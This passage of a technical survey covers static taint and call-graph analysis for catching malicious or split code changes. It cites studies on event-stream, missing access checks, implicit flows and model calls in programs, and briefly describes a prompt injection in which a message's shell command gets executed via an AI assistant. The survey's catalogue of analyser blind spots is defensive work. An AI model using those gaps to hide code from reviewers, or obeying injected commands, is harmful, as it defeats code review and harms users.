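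Time limits have a similar effect, because large programs with long paths take the longest to search. The slicer by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, has a three-minute limit. Their system also scores each slice separately, so if one slice writes a token to a file and another sends that file over the network, two middling scores won't trigger an alarm.

Some systems discard the relevant files before a model reads anything. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested security scanners on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. One scanner, DeepSec, first selects files without using a model, and its selection included a file from only 56 of the 108 vulnerable flows. Analysing the diff alone is the extreme case. In the token example, it would cover the new call to `load_token` but nothing of the request.

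### What to analyse together

| Split across | Code to analyse together | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | The changed function, its callers and the functions it calls | A result with no known recipient |
| Files | All files in the program, with imports resolved | An import that leads nowhere |
| Packages | The program and the exact installed version of each dependency | A call into a package whose code is missing |
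| Services | Senders, receivers and the messages or stored data between them | A trace that ends at a message or database |
| Successive changes | The whole program after each change, and the last audited version | A new path made mostly of old steps |

### Functions

Roughly a fifth to two-fifths of known vulnerabilities involve more than one function, depending on the definition. Li, Li and colleagues found that the code that needed fixing and the code that failed were in different functions in 24.3% of 769 vulnerabilities. *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* reports that the fix changed several functions in different ways for 22% of vulnerabilities in one dataset and 37% in another. These definitions cover mostly different cases. When Li, Li and colleagues tried counting the functions in each patch, they missed 91% of the vulnerabilities that fit their own definition.

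Reviewers need outside code more often than these figures suggest. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions and found none that could be shown to be vulnerable from the function alone. One case depended on whether a caller could pass a null pointer, and another on how the program declared a type. A reviewer therefore nearly always benefits from seeing callers and definitions, even though long chains are less common. All these vulnerabilities were accidental, so they don't show how an attacker would divide code.

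### Files

Tal and colleagues give good evidence that a file boundary alone doesn't hinder a tracer. In their test, 62 of the 108 flows crossed files. For nearly all of those, a tool got credit only if it located both the source and the sink to within two lines.

| Tool | Found within one file, of 46 | Found across files, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code, a static analyser | 40 (87%) | 49 (79%) |
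| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 32 (70%) | 53 (85%) |
| At least one of the two | 45 (98%) | 56 (90%) |

Snyk Code's lower rate across files came largely from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser. Excluding that class, it found 85% of the flows within files and 85% of those across files. All the researchers work for Snyk, which is a reason for some caution. The vulnerabilities came from demonstration programs or were added by the researchers, and they resemble ordinary flaws more than disguised attacks.

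The Claude Code agent followed data flows across files well without a taint tracer. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites studies in which models failed to track data across functions and files, but this agent did better across files than within them. Eight of its 14 misses within one file were in classes that its built-in review instructions exclude or restrict. Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in 8 minutes, while the comparable AI tools took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours.

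Giving the agent the analyser's findings did not visibly help. At medium effort, Opus 5 found on average 75% of each application's vulnerabilities with Snyk Code's findings and 76% without them. With the findings, it found 80 vulnerabilities, nine fewer than Snyk Code alone. The review instructions may explain part of this, and each setup ran only once. Even so, a reviewer can evidently receive a correct finding and fail to report it.

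The malware detector preprocessor by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues works on one source file at a time, so a later stage has to join any flow that continues in another file. *DONAPI* (2024) instead describes a detector that merges all the code involved in installing and importing a package into a single file before analysis. Nguyen and colleagues point out that concentrating on the install and import entry points risks missing dormant code in nested files.

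### Packages and the event-stream attack

The event-stream attack crossed several packages, and the harmful code was never in event-stream itself. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022), the new maintainer added `flatmap-stream` as a dependency on 9 September 2018 and allowed any compatible later version. The harmful version of `flatmap-stream` appeared on 5 October. Projects that accepted compatible updates then received it automatically.

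A reviewer could therefore have traced every flow in the September change and found nothing, because the harmful version didn't exist yet. The queries by Froh and colleagues report new dependencies, so they would at least have drawn attention to the package. After that, the system has to repeat the analysis whenever the installed version changes, even if the project's own code hasn't.

npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains that the attack targeted one application, the Bitcoin wallet Copay. The harmful code was encrypted and ran only in Copay's release builds, where it altered a file in another dependency. The altered code then took account data and private keys from users' wallets. To see the whole behaviour, an analyst needed event-stream, `flatmap-stream`, the altered dependency and Copay's build process.

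Arvanitis and colleagues think static analysis alone would probably have missed the attack, because so much of the code was encrypted. They also note that analysts usually run such tools on a project's repository, but the harmful code was only in the package on npm. Running the code would probably not have revealed the attack either, unless the test reproduced Copay's build. A simpler check, comparing the capabilities of `flatmap-stream` between versions, might have flagged the update, because the package only transformed data and had no reason to use the file system. Instead, a developer noticed an unexpected warning about an outdated function on 29 October, and npm removed the package on 26 November.

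Detectors that read one package at a time can't make these connections. *MalTotal* (2026) describes one such detector, which cannot detect attacks through a malicious dependency. The detector also had trouble with a package that launched a separate script containing the harmful code.

### Services and Android apps

Values also pass between separate programs through web requests, queues and databases. No function call joins the two sides, so a tracer has to match the sender with the receiver by an address, a queue name or a database field.

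The boundary between server and browser caused most of Snyk Code's trouble with cross-site scripting. In five of the seven cross-site scripting flaws that crossed files, data went from server code to a browser page. Snyk Code found none of the five, and Claude Code with Opus 5 found two. The AI tools together also found seven real vulnerabilities that were missing from both the reference list and Snyk Code's results. In six of these, data passed through third-party code, and in four it went from the server to the browser. Models can apparently follow some data flows that a taint tracker's rules don't cover.

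Android researchers faced an earlier form of this problem. An Android app consists of components, such as screens and background services, which communicate through messages called intents. The operating system delivers the intents, so an ordinary call graph has no edge from sender to receiver. An analyser can add the edge by working out which intents each component may send and matching them with those that other components accept.

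Behaviour can also be split across cooperating apps. One app may have permission to read the user's contacts but not to use the network, while another can use the network but not read contacts. Neither can leak the contacts alone, so the analyser has to consider them together. Analysing every pair from scratch is slow, because a hundred apps form 4,950 pairs. It is faster to summarise each app once, recording which sensitive values leave it and where incoming values go, and then match the summaries. A company with many services could do the same.

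### Successive changes

An author can also add the parts of a behaviour over several changes. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) collects 15 serious Python vulnerabilities, each introduced by two or more harmless-looking commits. They took 3.1 commits on average, spread over periods from 21 days to more than three and a half years. Two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, gave a relevant warning on at least one contributing commit in 2 of the 15 cases. With all the code present, they gave a relevant warning in 4.

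Timing was therefore the smaller problem for these scanners. They missed the flaw even in the finished code in 11 cases, often because a project function wrapped the dangerous call or because the flaw was a missing check. The test did not include CodeQL, which traces data more deeply. Majumdar chose only cases in which every commit looked harmless, so these rates don't apply to vulnerabilities in general.

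Majumdar argues that even a perfect analysis of the whole codebase would need a record of earlier commits to observe the flow. This seems too strong, because the program contains the entire flow once the last part is added, and an analysis run after that change can find it. The history still helps the reviewer, because it shows who added each step of the path and when. If one account added the source, the sink and the connection between them in separate changes, the path deserves a closer look, although most such paths will be ordinary development.

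### How often attackers split code

Few known malicious packages split their behaviour with another package. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) covers 6,320 malicious packages and identifies 12 groups in which one depended on another. Eleven groups were on npm and one was on PyPI, the main Python registry. The groups averaged about two packages each, so together they make up less than half a percent of the total. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* reports that 80.3% of malicious npm packages used no evasion technique.

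Similarity to past attacks is a strong signal for this kind of malware because attackers often reuse code. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* compares two detectors that run the same model. The one that first retrieved known malware for comparison had recall 49 percentage points higher than the one that classified the code alone. Tracing would probably have missed about 21% of the malicious packages because the attack was in a place that code-analysis tools don't scan, such as the package's configuration file.

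These samples contain only attacks that somebody caught, so they probably understate how common careful splitting is. The groups linked by dependencies stayed active longer than other kinds of campaign, perhaps because the attackers first published a harmless package and waited. One decision-tree detector provides some evidence that seeing the parts together matters. Its success rate rose from 3.2% to 79.3% when data collection and data theft occurred together.

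A team screening new public packages will probably gain more at first by comparing them with known malware than by tracing data flow. Tracing is more valuable for insiders' code and for updates to trusted packages, where an attacker has time to fit the parts of an attack into an existing program.

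## Data flows that the analysis does not see

An attacker who has time to fit an attack into an existing program needs only one step that the tracer can't follow. Ordinary programs contain many such steps because tools leave some kinds of flow out of the data-flow graph.

An analysis is sound if its graph includes every call and flow that could happen at run time. Practical tools are not sound, partly by choice. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019) explains that they often do not approximate difficult language features when doing so would make the analysis too slow or the results less useful. Livshits and colleagues used the name "soundiness" for this compromise, in which a tool covers most of the language and knowingly omits a few features. As *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) summarises the argument, researchers should compare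 an analyser's results with what programs do when they run, and report how the omissions affect those results.

A user rarely learns which omissions affect a particular program. Even the tools' developers may not know whether a gap is deliberate. For *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026), Rafieian, Hicks and Wei reported missing calls to the maintainers of three Java analysers. Soot's maintainers confirmed four of five reports and fixed three. WALA's maintainers confirmed two as limitations and called a third an intended trade-off that they should document better.

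### Gaps inside one program

| Gap | Sign it leaves | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Call chosen at run time | A call with no known target, or with very many | A model of how the framework picks the function, or an edge to every compatible function |
| Reflection | A lookup of a class or function by a name that isn't a fixed string | A run-time trace of the names |
| Generated code | A call that runs text as code | A separate alert, and analysis of the generated text |
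| Callback or event | A function that nothing in the project seems to call | A model of the framework that calls it |
| Shared mutable object | A value that enters a map, list or global variable, where the trace stops | An edge from each write to each read of that object |

One call missing from a call graph can hide a large part of a program from the analysis. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used Joern to build call graphs of two Python programs, then ran the programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph connected only 11 of 134 functions to the program's entry points, but 113 of the other 123 ran during the tests, 86 of them in the project's own test script. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions that the graph showed as unreachable ran. The researchers chose programs for which Joern disagreed with a hand-made graph, so these rates don't apply to Python in general.

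Restoring four edges would make 50 of asciinema's 113 functions reachable. Three belong to the code that picks a command. The program stores a class for each command, such as play or record, and later calls whichever one the user asked for. The fourth leads to a function that the program supplies as a parameter's default value.

A program that uses reflection finds a class or function by name at run time. Tools can often follow this if the name is a fixed string. Rafieian and colleagues traced one failure in OPAL, another Java analyser, to a line that does not resolve the name when it comes from a variable. Generated code is harder to analyse because it may not exist until the program runs. Such code is one reason the slicer by Nguyen and colleagues returned nothing for many npm packages.

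A callback is a function that a program hands to other code to call later, such as when a timer expires. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) gives an example in which a short Java program stores a callback and then runs it. With default settings, Soot's call graph lacked the call, while WALA's included it. Any analysis built on Soot's graph would miss a vulnerability inside that callback.

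Such disagreements are a useful warning. Zhong and colleagues also compare methods within one tool. Class hierarchy analysis should find every call that variable type analysis finds, plus some false ones. If variable type analysis reports a call that class hierarchy analysis lacks, at least one of them is wrong. This check doesn't require knowing the true call graph, but it can't reveal a call that both methods miss.

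The analysis can lose track of a value when one function stores it in a shared object and another reads it later. Rafieian and colleagues investigated a missing call in WALA's call graph that looked like a reflection problem. The program stored a plugin's details in a map and read them back elsewhere. WALA had no model of maps in that configuration, so it did not trace the details to the code that used them.

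### How many calls the graphs miss

Call-graph recall is the share of real calls that the graph contains. Researchers measure it against calls recorded while the program runs or against a graph built by hand.

| Programs | Compared with | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 31 Java programs | Calls recorded during runs | 88.4% (median) |
| Python packages | Hand-made graphs | 69.9% (average) |
| 39 Python projects | Calls recorded during runs | 49% |
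| Android apps | Functions that ran | 39% |

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite the Java figure from a 2020 study by Sui and colleagues. Both Python figures are for the same tool. *PyCG* (2021) introduced it, and *DyPyBench* (2024) compared it with real runs. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) attributes many of the Android misses to implicit calls, which the system makes without any call in the app's code.

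For JavaScript, *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) cites an earlier paper in which recall, averaged over individual calls, was typically above 80%. One version of the same method missed 15,060 recorded calls in the newer tests. Recall also depends on what the researchers count. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a test in which PyCG's recall was 0.76 with every function as a starting point and 0.61 along chains of calls from the program's real entry points.

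The hand-made graphs may make the tools look better than they are. In asciinema, 57 of the 66 functions that neither Joern nor the hand-made graph could reach did run. The 49% figure, however, makes Python look worse for taint tracking than it is, because most of those misses were calls on built-in types such as lists, and taint tools often have separate rules for these.

If misses were independent, a tracer would follow a path of three calls to the end 69% of the time at the Java rate and 12% at the lower Python rate. In practice misses cluster, as in asciinema, so a tracer may follow nearly every path in one program and almost none in another.

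Small test programs show little of these differences. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports 100% recall for its Python call graphs on a fixed set of test cases. Rafieian and colleagues found that only 2.9% of the missing calls in their real Java programs matched a pattern from a collection of small, single-feature tests. A team should therefore measure recall on its own code by recording the calls made during its tests and checking whether the graph contains them.

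### Known vulnerabilities that CodeQL misses

Tests on known vulnerabilities measure the whole tool, including its queries and its lists of sources and sinks. *QLPro* (2025) reports that CodeQL's official rules found 24 vulnerabilities, or 38.7% of the test set, while a system that combines a language model with static analysis found 41. The paper attributes several misses to the official source and sink definitions, which is consistent with the IRIS results.

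*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) cites a much larger study, in which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 published vulnerabilities. CodeQL detected 171 of them, about 4%, and versions released before the fix could detect 83 of those. CodeQL may have no suitable query for some of the vulnerabilities it missed, so the low total is weak evidence about missing edges. The more useful result for a review system is that 21 detected vulnerabilities disappeared from the results after a version change, and 17 never came back. If a finding disappears after an upgrade and the code has not changed, that is a reason to run the old version again and compare.

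Tang and colleagues tested three releases of CodeQL and two other tools on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects. Half the snapshots contained a known vulnerability and half its fix. They calculated the chance that a vulnerable snapshot would get more warnings than a fixed one, counting ties as half. For every tool and release, this chance was between 0.495 and 0.526, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

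These tests counted any relevant warning in a file that the fix had changed. The researchers examined the largest drops in score within projects and found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings touched a line that the fix had changed. In the web proxy HAProxy, a perfect score in one year came from warnings in a file other than the one the developers fixed. Recall figures can therefore be far too high when any warning in roughly the right place is counted.

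### Where data leaves the program

| Boundary | Sign it leaves | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Database or file | A sensitive value reaches a write, or a sink receives a value from a read | Edges between writes and reads of the same table, column or path |
| Queue or service | The trace ends where the program sends a message | A model that matches senders with receivers, or a run-time trace of messages |
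| Another language | A call to a function whose body is in another language | A summary of that function, or an edge from every argument to the result |
| Unavailable dependency | An import with no code behind it | Analysis of the exact installed version, or a separate alert |
| Code added during the build | Released files that the repository doesn't explain | Analysis of the finished release, and comparison with an independent build |

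Suppose `build_record` stores its record in a database, and a nightly job reads the record and sends it to a remote host. As with a value saved to a file, the tracer finds two separate flows and can join them only if it has an edge from the write to the read.

The simplest rule joins every database write to every database read. With 30 writes and 50 reads, that adds 1,500 edges, most of them false. If the program spreads its writes and reads evenly over ten tables, matching them by table reduces the total to 150, and matching by column reduces it further. To match by table or column, the tracer must determine the table's name. If the program assembles the name at run time and the tracer can't determine it, the tracer must either join that write to every read or report it separately. The same applies to files and their paths.

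A stored value may be older than the change under review. If a program saved tokens in a column last year and a new change reads that column, the code that wrote them may no longer exist. A team can cover this case by adding the columns and files that hold credentials to the analysis's list of sources. It can also store a unique dummy value during a test and search outgoing requests for it, which checks the whole route without relying on names. The search will fail if the program encrypts or compresses the value before sending it.

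Researchers have built summaries of how data crosses other boundaries. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including TAJ for web requests and FlowDroid and IccTA for Android. PolyCruise tracks values between programming languages while the program runs, and FlowDist does the same between the parts of a distributed system. Run-time tools like these record real flows rather than infer them, but only for the inputs that the test supplies.

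A dependency may be missing because the tracer never received its code or because the project doesn't build. Build failures are a particular problem for anyone comparing releases, since old versions may no longer compile. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which only 38% of the change history of 100 Java projects still compiled. A run that finishes may still have skipped files. In Tang and colleagues' own tests, every Semgrep run reported success, although 79% of the cases had parser or timeout messages. GitHub (2026) says that CodeQL now skips JavaScript files that appear to be minified (compressed for faster download) unless a setting includes them.

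A review system should therefore compare the files in the release with the files the tool analysed, and list those the tool skipped. If a skipped file changed, the reviewer should get it some other way. The comparison must use the finished release, because code can also enter during the build, as it did in the SolarWinds attack.

### Calls to language models

Programs increasingly insert values into the placeholders of a prompt template, send the prompt to a language model, and use the answer as text, data or code. A tracer works out how data flows through an ordinary function by reading its code, but Xu and colleagues point out that no such code exists for the model's answer. CodeQL and Semgrep treat the answer as untainted, so they stop tracing any path that goes through the model.

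Their system, PRISM, bases its summary on examples of what went into the prompt and what came out. It describes how much of a placeholder's content survives at five levels:

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The exact words | A phrase from the question appears in the answer |
| Semantic | The meaning, in other words | A bug report becomes a reworded task |
| Compressed | The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
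| Signal | A decision, number or category | A product review becomes a score |
| Blocked or absent | Nothing visible | The answer shows no trace of an instruction |

It also distinguishes plain language, structured data such as JSON, and executable output such as code or shell commands. The same content is more dangerous in a command the program will run than in a sentence. Two researchers drafted 15 labels from these distinctions and added ten after reading 200 examples. A placeholder can have several of the 25 labels, because a model may both copy a word from it and use it to write something new.

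Four labels mean that the content has no effect on the answer: the model ignored it, lacked the context or ability to use it, or refused. If *L(p)* is the set of labels for placeholder *p* and *N* contains those four labels, then

$$\mathrm{reach}(p)\iff L(p)\not\subseteq N$$

$$\mathrm{tainted}(\text{answer})\iff \text{some tainted placeholder } p \text{ has } \mathrm{reach}(p)$$

An analyser can use this rule wherever it would otherwise need a function summary. The labels apply only to one call in the program, because the same value may dominate one prompt and have no effect in another.

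To collect examples, an agent found model calls in public Python programs, inferred a plausible value for each placeholder and ran the prompts. This gave 8,119 pairs of placeholder and answer. Three language models labelled every pair, discussed disagreements for up to three rounds, and kept the labels that at least two supported. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 7% of pairs, every label was one of the four that block the flow.

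For the main test, three people judged 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous sink. They decided that in 110 of the pairs, an attacker who controlled the placeholder could reach the sink.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every answer as tainted | 31.2% | 100% |
| Ask DeepSeek-v4 about the whole flow | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| PRISM, with GPT-5.5 tracing the code | 72.5% | 93.6% |

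PRISM first discards placeholders with only blocking labels. A language model then judges whether the answer can reach the sink through the rest of the code. If the share of blocked placeholders in the test was close to 7%, the first step removed only a few of the 243 harmless combinations, so most of the improvement in precision over the first row probably came from the second step, which the study didn't test alone.

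Each label also comes from one model answer to one plausible value. An attacker can choose another value, which may affect the model's answer even if the first value did not. Xu and colleagues accept that the summary is only as reliable as its labels. If the program can run the model's answer as code, a cautious system would keep the edge regardless of the label.

PRISM also correctly classified six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and the fixed version of each. In one, an attacker's message contained a shell command, which the model turned into a request that the program executed. With only six vulnerabilities, perfect detection is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 61% at 95% confidence.

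The same summaries can shorten a backward slice, because a slicer can leave out code that only prepares ignored placeholders. Xu and colleagues report an average reduction of 23% in the 14 files where the method removed anything. The average over all 295 files was 1.1%.

When a reviewer is looking for stolen credentials, a call to an outside model is often a sink, because the program sends the prompt to another company's server. If the token program used such a model to summarise each record, the prompt would carry the token off the machine, even if the token did not appear in the summary.

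### How many uncertain edges to add

A conservative edge is one the tracer adds wherever it can't rule out a flow. Treating every model answer as tainted is an extreme case, and it missed none of the 110 real flows but reported 243 false ones.

Edges like these quickly fill a reviewer's context. If one unresolved call has 200 possible targets of 150 tokens each, showing them all takes 30,000 tokens, almost four times the limit in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. At most a few of the 200 are relevant. In that experiment, even 128,000 tokens of repository code brought no gain.

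A system can instead rank the candidates and add only the most likely ones. *Call Me Maybe* (2025) trained a neural network to do this for 50 npm packages. The right function ranked first for 42% of calls and in the top five for 72%. Adding five edges for that call instead of 200 would reduce the code from 30,000 tokens to 750. The accuracy figures may be too high, because the tests used calls that CodeQL had already resolved, and the calls it can't resolve are probably harder.

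The number of edges the tracer adds should also depend on the value being traced. A broad search is worth the extra reading for a credential, since few functions should ever receive one, but for an ordinary user name it would reach much of the program. Conservative paths should rank below resolved paths and be labeled, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake an assumed call for an established one. The system can show each assumed step as a single line until the reviewer asks for more.

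A tool can change its verdict from "unreachable" to "unknown" instead of adding edges. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that does this when a function looks likely to have hidden callers, for example because it has a private name or no known connections. The rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five that concerned security warnings. The functions behind those warnings looked normal, and the missing calls were several steps earlier. A tool should therefore report a gap where the trace stops, because the code beyond it may show no sign of a problem.

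The analyser can produce such reports itself. Rafieian and colleagues recorded 1,459 calls that happened at run time but were missing from the graphs of three Java tools. For some of these calls, a language model proposed a cause and the responsible place in the tool's code. Their system accepted the explanation only if a monitor detected the proposed cause in the running program, a small test program reproduced the missing call, and the tool triggered a warning at the proposed place when it analysed that test. The system confirmed 151 causes directly and matched another 1,227 calls to them.

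The warnings then remained in the tool and need no further test runs. On eight new programs, they covered 75% to 83% of the causes, depending on the tool. Rafieian and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, because a warning with no recorded missing call may still be correct. A team using these warnings for review would need to find out how many appear in an ordinary change.

A team can also add calls recorded during tests directly to the graph. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* reports that this never adds an impossible call, but it misses code that the tests don't run, and the program has to build first. The team should choose tests that run its busiest dispatch code, where a few edges may connect dozens of functions, as in asciinema. It should also keep the static edges, because planted code may stay inactive during tests.

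Sometimes it is easier to change the program so that the analysis can follow it. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent reports on 47 calls that the analysis had missed and asked it to rewrite the code without changing what it did. In 30 cases the new version passed its tests and no longer had the gap, sometimes because the agent had replaced the call with one that the tool could follow. One edit replaced a reflective lookup with an ordinary object and restored 31 calls. A project could require this style in the modules that handle credentials and make authors justify any new reflective call there.

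## Harmful behaviour with no flow to a sensitive sink

Even a tracer with no gaps would show only whether a listed value can reach a listed operation. A code change can do harm without affecting that result. It may remove a permission check, make an ordinary calculation return the wrong figure, or add code that runs only under a rare condition. It may also reveal a secret through the branch the program takes, without copying the secret anywhere.

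| Harm | What a taint query shows | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or weakened permission check | The same path with or without the check | Queries for unguarded operations, comparison with similar code, tests with two accounts |
| Wrong result in ordinary computation | Nothing unusual | Tests of intended behaviour |
| Hidden trigger condition | At most a path, without the condition | Run-time backdoor detection, queries for known techniques |
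| Implicit flow | Nothing | Control dependences on the most sensitive values |
| Code injected during a build | Nothing, if the tool reads only the repository | Analysis on the build machine, independent builds |
| Theft that resembles a normal feature | The path | Judgement of the code's purpose |

### Missing permission checks

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares two faults in a small invoicing program. In one, text from a web request becomes part of a database command, which a taint rule can report. In the other, a page returns whichever invoice the request names and checks only that the user has logged in, so any user can read any invoice. The invoice number flows from the request to the database in both the faulty version and the corrected one, which only adds a condition on the owner. The faulty code would be correct in a program whose users share their invoices,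 so no general rule can identify it as a fault.

A team that knows its own policy can write the rule itself. For a sensitive operation *k* and a set of guards *G*,

$$\mathrm{unguarded}(k)\iff\text{some path from an entry point to } k \text{ avoids every guard in } G$$

The tool removes the guards from the control-flow graph, searches from each entry point, and reports every sensitive operation it can still reach. Running this search before and after a change also catches a deleted check.

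Standard rules do poorly without such knowledge. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 web applications, and CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. An agent that audited each repository without further guidance found 3. The team's system, ABSENTIA, found 19 with the same model.

ABSENTIA first lists the application's routes, the addresses and methods through which users send requests. For each route, an agent writes what the code should guarantee, such as "only the owning account can read this invoice". It then looks for the code that enforces the guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break it. The applications had a median of 220 routes, and the unguided agent stopped after an average of 59 of its 200 permitted turns, so it probably never read most of the routes. ABSENTIA's reports still need checking, since a second model confirmed only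 51% of them.

### Checks that are present but wrong

A guard has to check that the right person has a strong enough permission over the right object, and stop the request if the check fails. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in open-source applications. Of these, 40 had no check, 41 checked the wrong object, 12 relied on an identity that the client had chosen, and 9 didn't stop the request when the check failed. A query that only looks for a guard could therefore miss up to 64% of these flaws.

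One of the flaws was in code that deletes a personal access token, a credential that lets other programs use a service. The code used a permission library to check whether the user could delete the token described by a record. But it built that record from the user's own identity and the token number in the request, without reading the stored token's owner. The check therefore passed for every user, and a user who learned another person's token number could delete that token.

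Data-flow analysis can expose this kind of fault if it starts from the guard instead of a sink. FLINT, the tool by Yang and colleagues, works out whether each value in a check comes from the logged-in user, the request, a stored record or a constant. A language model proposes possible guards, and FLINT accepts only those it can confirm from the code. In this case no value came from the stored token, so FLINT rejected the check. The same model had missed the flaw when given only the relevant code.

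Yang and colleagues also tested 69 endpoints (the functions that handle requests) before and after a published fix. The percentages are averages over 35 repositories. All the systems except CodeQL used the same model.

| System | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (no Go code) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model given a fixed selection of code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
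| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

The general agents did best here, whereas the unguided agent in the ABSENTIA study found almost nothing. The two studies used different models and flaws, and Yang and colleagues also told the agents which endpoint to examine. A reviewer similarly knows where to look when a change edits the endpoint itself. When the change edits a shared permission function, the review system should list the endpoints that depend on it.

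Persuasive but false claims have little effect on FLINT. The researchers gave it 2,926 false claims that some piece of real code was a guard, and none led it to clear an access known to be unguarded. This matters if a hostile author has written a convincing check. But FLINT's reports are long. In five whole applications, it had a definite finding for 49% of the request handlers. The researchers read 24 of its highest-ranked findings there and judged eight to be real or plausible, seven to have low impact and nine to be wrong.

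### Comparison with code that has the check

Similarity retrieval is useful for finding missing checks, because the evidence is a difference between two functions that may never exchange a value. Yamaguchi, Wressnegger and colleagues (2013), in *Chucky*, automated this comparison for C programs:

1. Chucky picks a source or sink in the function under review, such as a call that copies memory.
2. It finds other functions that use the same source or sink and keeps those with the most similar calls and data types. Between 10 and 30 functions worked well.
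3. It traces values within each function and keeps only the conditions related to that source or sink.
4. It turns each function's conditions into a vector and reports functions that differ strongly from the norm.

If nine out of ten functions check a length before copying data, the tenth stands out. Chucky, which looks for such missing checks, led its developers to 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the chat program Pidgin and the image library LibTIFF.

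The method assumes that most of the similar code is correct, so it would have had trouble with the OpenEMR case, where the sibling pages also lacked the permission check. Chucky also ignores numbers, negations and the direction of comparisons, so it can detect a missing length check but not a raised limit. Detecting a weakened check requires comparing the condition before and after the change, or testing at the limit.

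FLINT makes a similar comparison between endpoints. It reports an endpoint if at least two others that handle the same type of object have a stronger guard. This exposed a flaw in a plugin for the chat platform Mattermost that let users restore deleted comments they didn't own, although they could delete or edit only their own. But in a test on 41 known flaws, the comparison added only one detection to those FLINT had already made. A review system can offer the same evidence by retrieving several functions that perform the same operation and showing the conditions in each. Showing several makes it less likely that one faulty example will mislead the reviewer.

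### Implicit flows

An explicit flow copies or transforms a value. An implicit flow passes information through the choice of which branch runs. *Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* (2014) gives the textbook example, here in Python:

```python
l = 0
if h: l = 1
```

If `h` is a secret that is either 0 or 1, `l` ends up with the same value, although no statement copies `h`. Ordinary taint tracking doesn't mark `l` as secret.

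A tracer can track how a branch's condition affects the assignments inside the branch by treating each assignment as if it also read the condition. *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) describes a tool that adds these reads before the search, so the search follows them like any other data flow.

This rule treats far too much code as secret. Suppose the token program logs in with its token and continues only if the login succeeds. Everything it does afterwards depends on the token, so the tracer would flag every report it sends, even before anyone added the token to a record. *Liberalizing Dependency* (2010) points out that access-control checks and exception handling routinely create implicit flows. The rule also marks variables that reveal nothing, such as one that receives the same value in both branches.

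King, Hicks and colleagues measured this in *Implicit Flows*, using login and encryption code from two Java libraries. Their tool raised 887 alarms. All 17 alarms about explicit flows were real, but only 145 of the 870 about implicit flows were. Most of the false alarms concerned exceptions. If a line might crash after the program has checked a secret, the crash could reveal the result of the check, and the tool often couldn't prove that the line wouldn't crash. Ordinary conditions caused 25 alarms, about 30% of them false.

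King and colleagues suggest showing explicit flows first, then implicit flows from ordinary conditions, and finally implicit flows from exceptions. In their data, a reviewer who stopped before the exceptions would read 42 alarms, about 35 of them real. That list is manageable but omits most of the 162 real leaks.

Tracking implicit flows seems to add little when the flaws are accidental. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) examined 56 programs with known security problems and found that explicit flows were enough to detect most of the problems. Tracking implicit flows increased the spread of sensitive labels by over 40%. *Mystra* (2026), which describes a newer taint-tracking system for JavaScript, leaves out implicit flows, citing a 36.7-fold slowdown in an earlier tool and no demonstrated improvement in detecting the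 vulnerabilities it targets.

Malicious code is different because its author can choose to use an implicit flow. *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* (2009) argues that analysers should track these flows in malicious code, while in other code they are often harmless. The study by Staicu and colleagues is consistent with this, since implicit flows mattered only for some programs that collect private information about users, and those programs belong to the one group the researchers describe as potentially malicious.

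Some tools let the user choose whether to track implicit flows. The Android analyser FlowDroid has had this option since 2013 (Eric, 2013, *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows*). A review system could track these flows only for credentials and only for conditions in or near the change. The warning sign is a branch that depends on the content of a credential, rather than on whether the credential exists or a login succeeded. Few functions need such a branch, so a person can read each one.

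### When the path is there but looks legitimate

In the cases so far, the tracer either finds no path or finds the same path in harmful and harmless code. Code that steals data can have a complete path and still pass review because the path looks like that of a normal feature.

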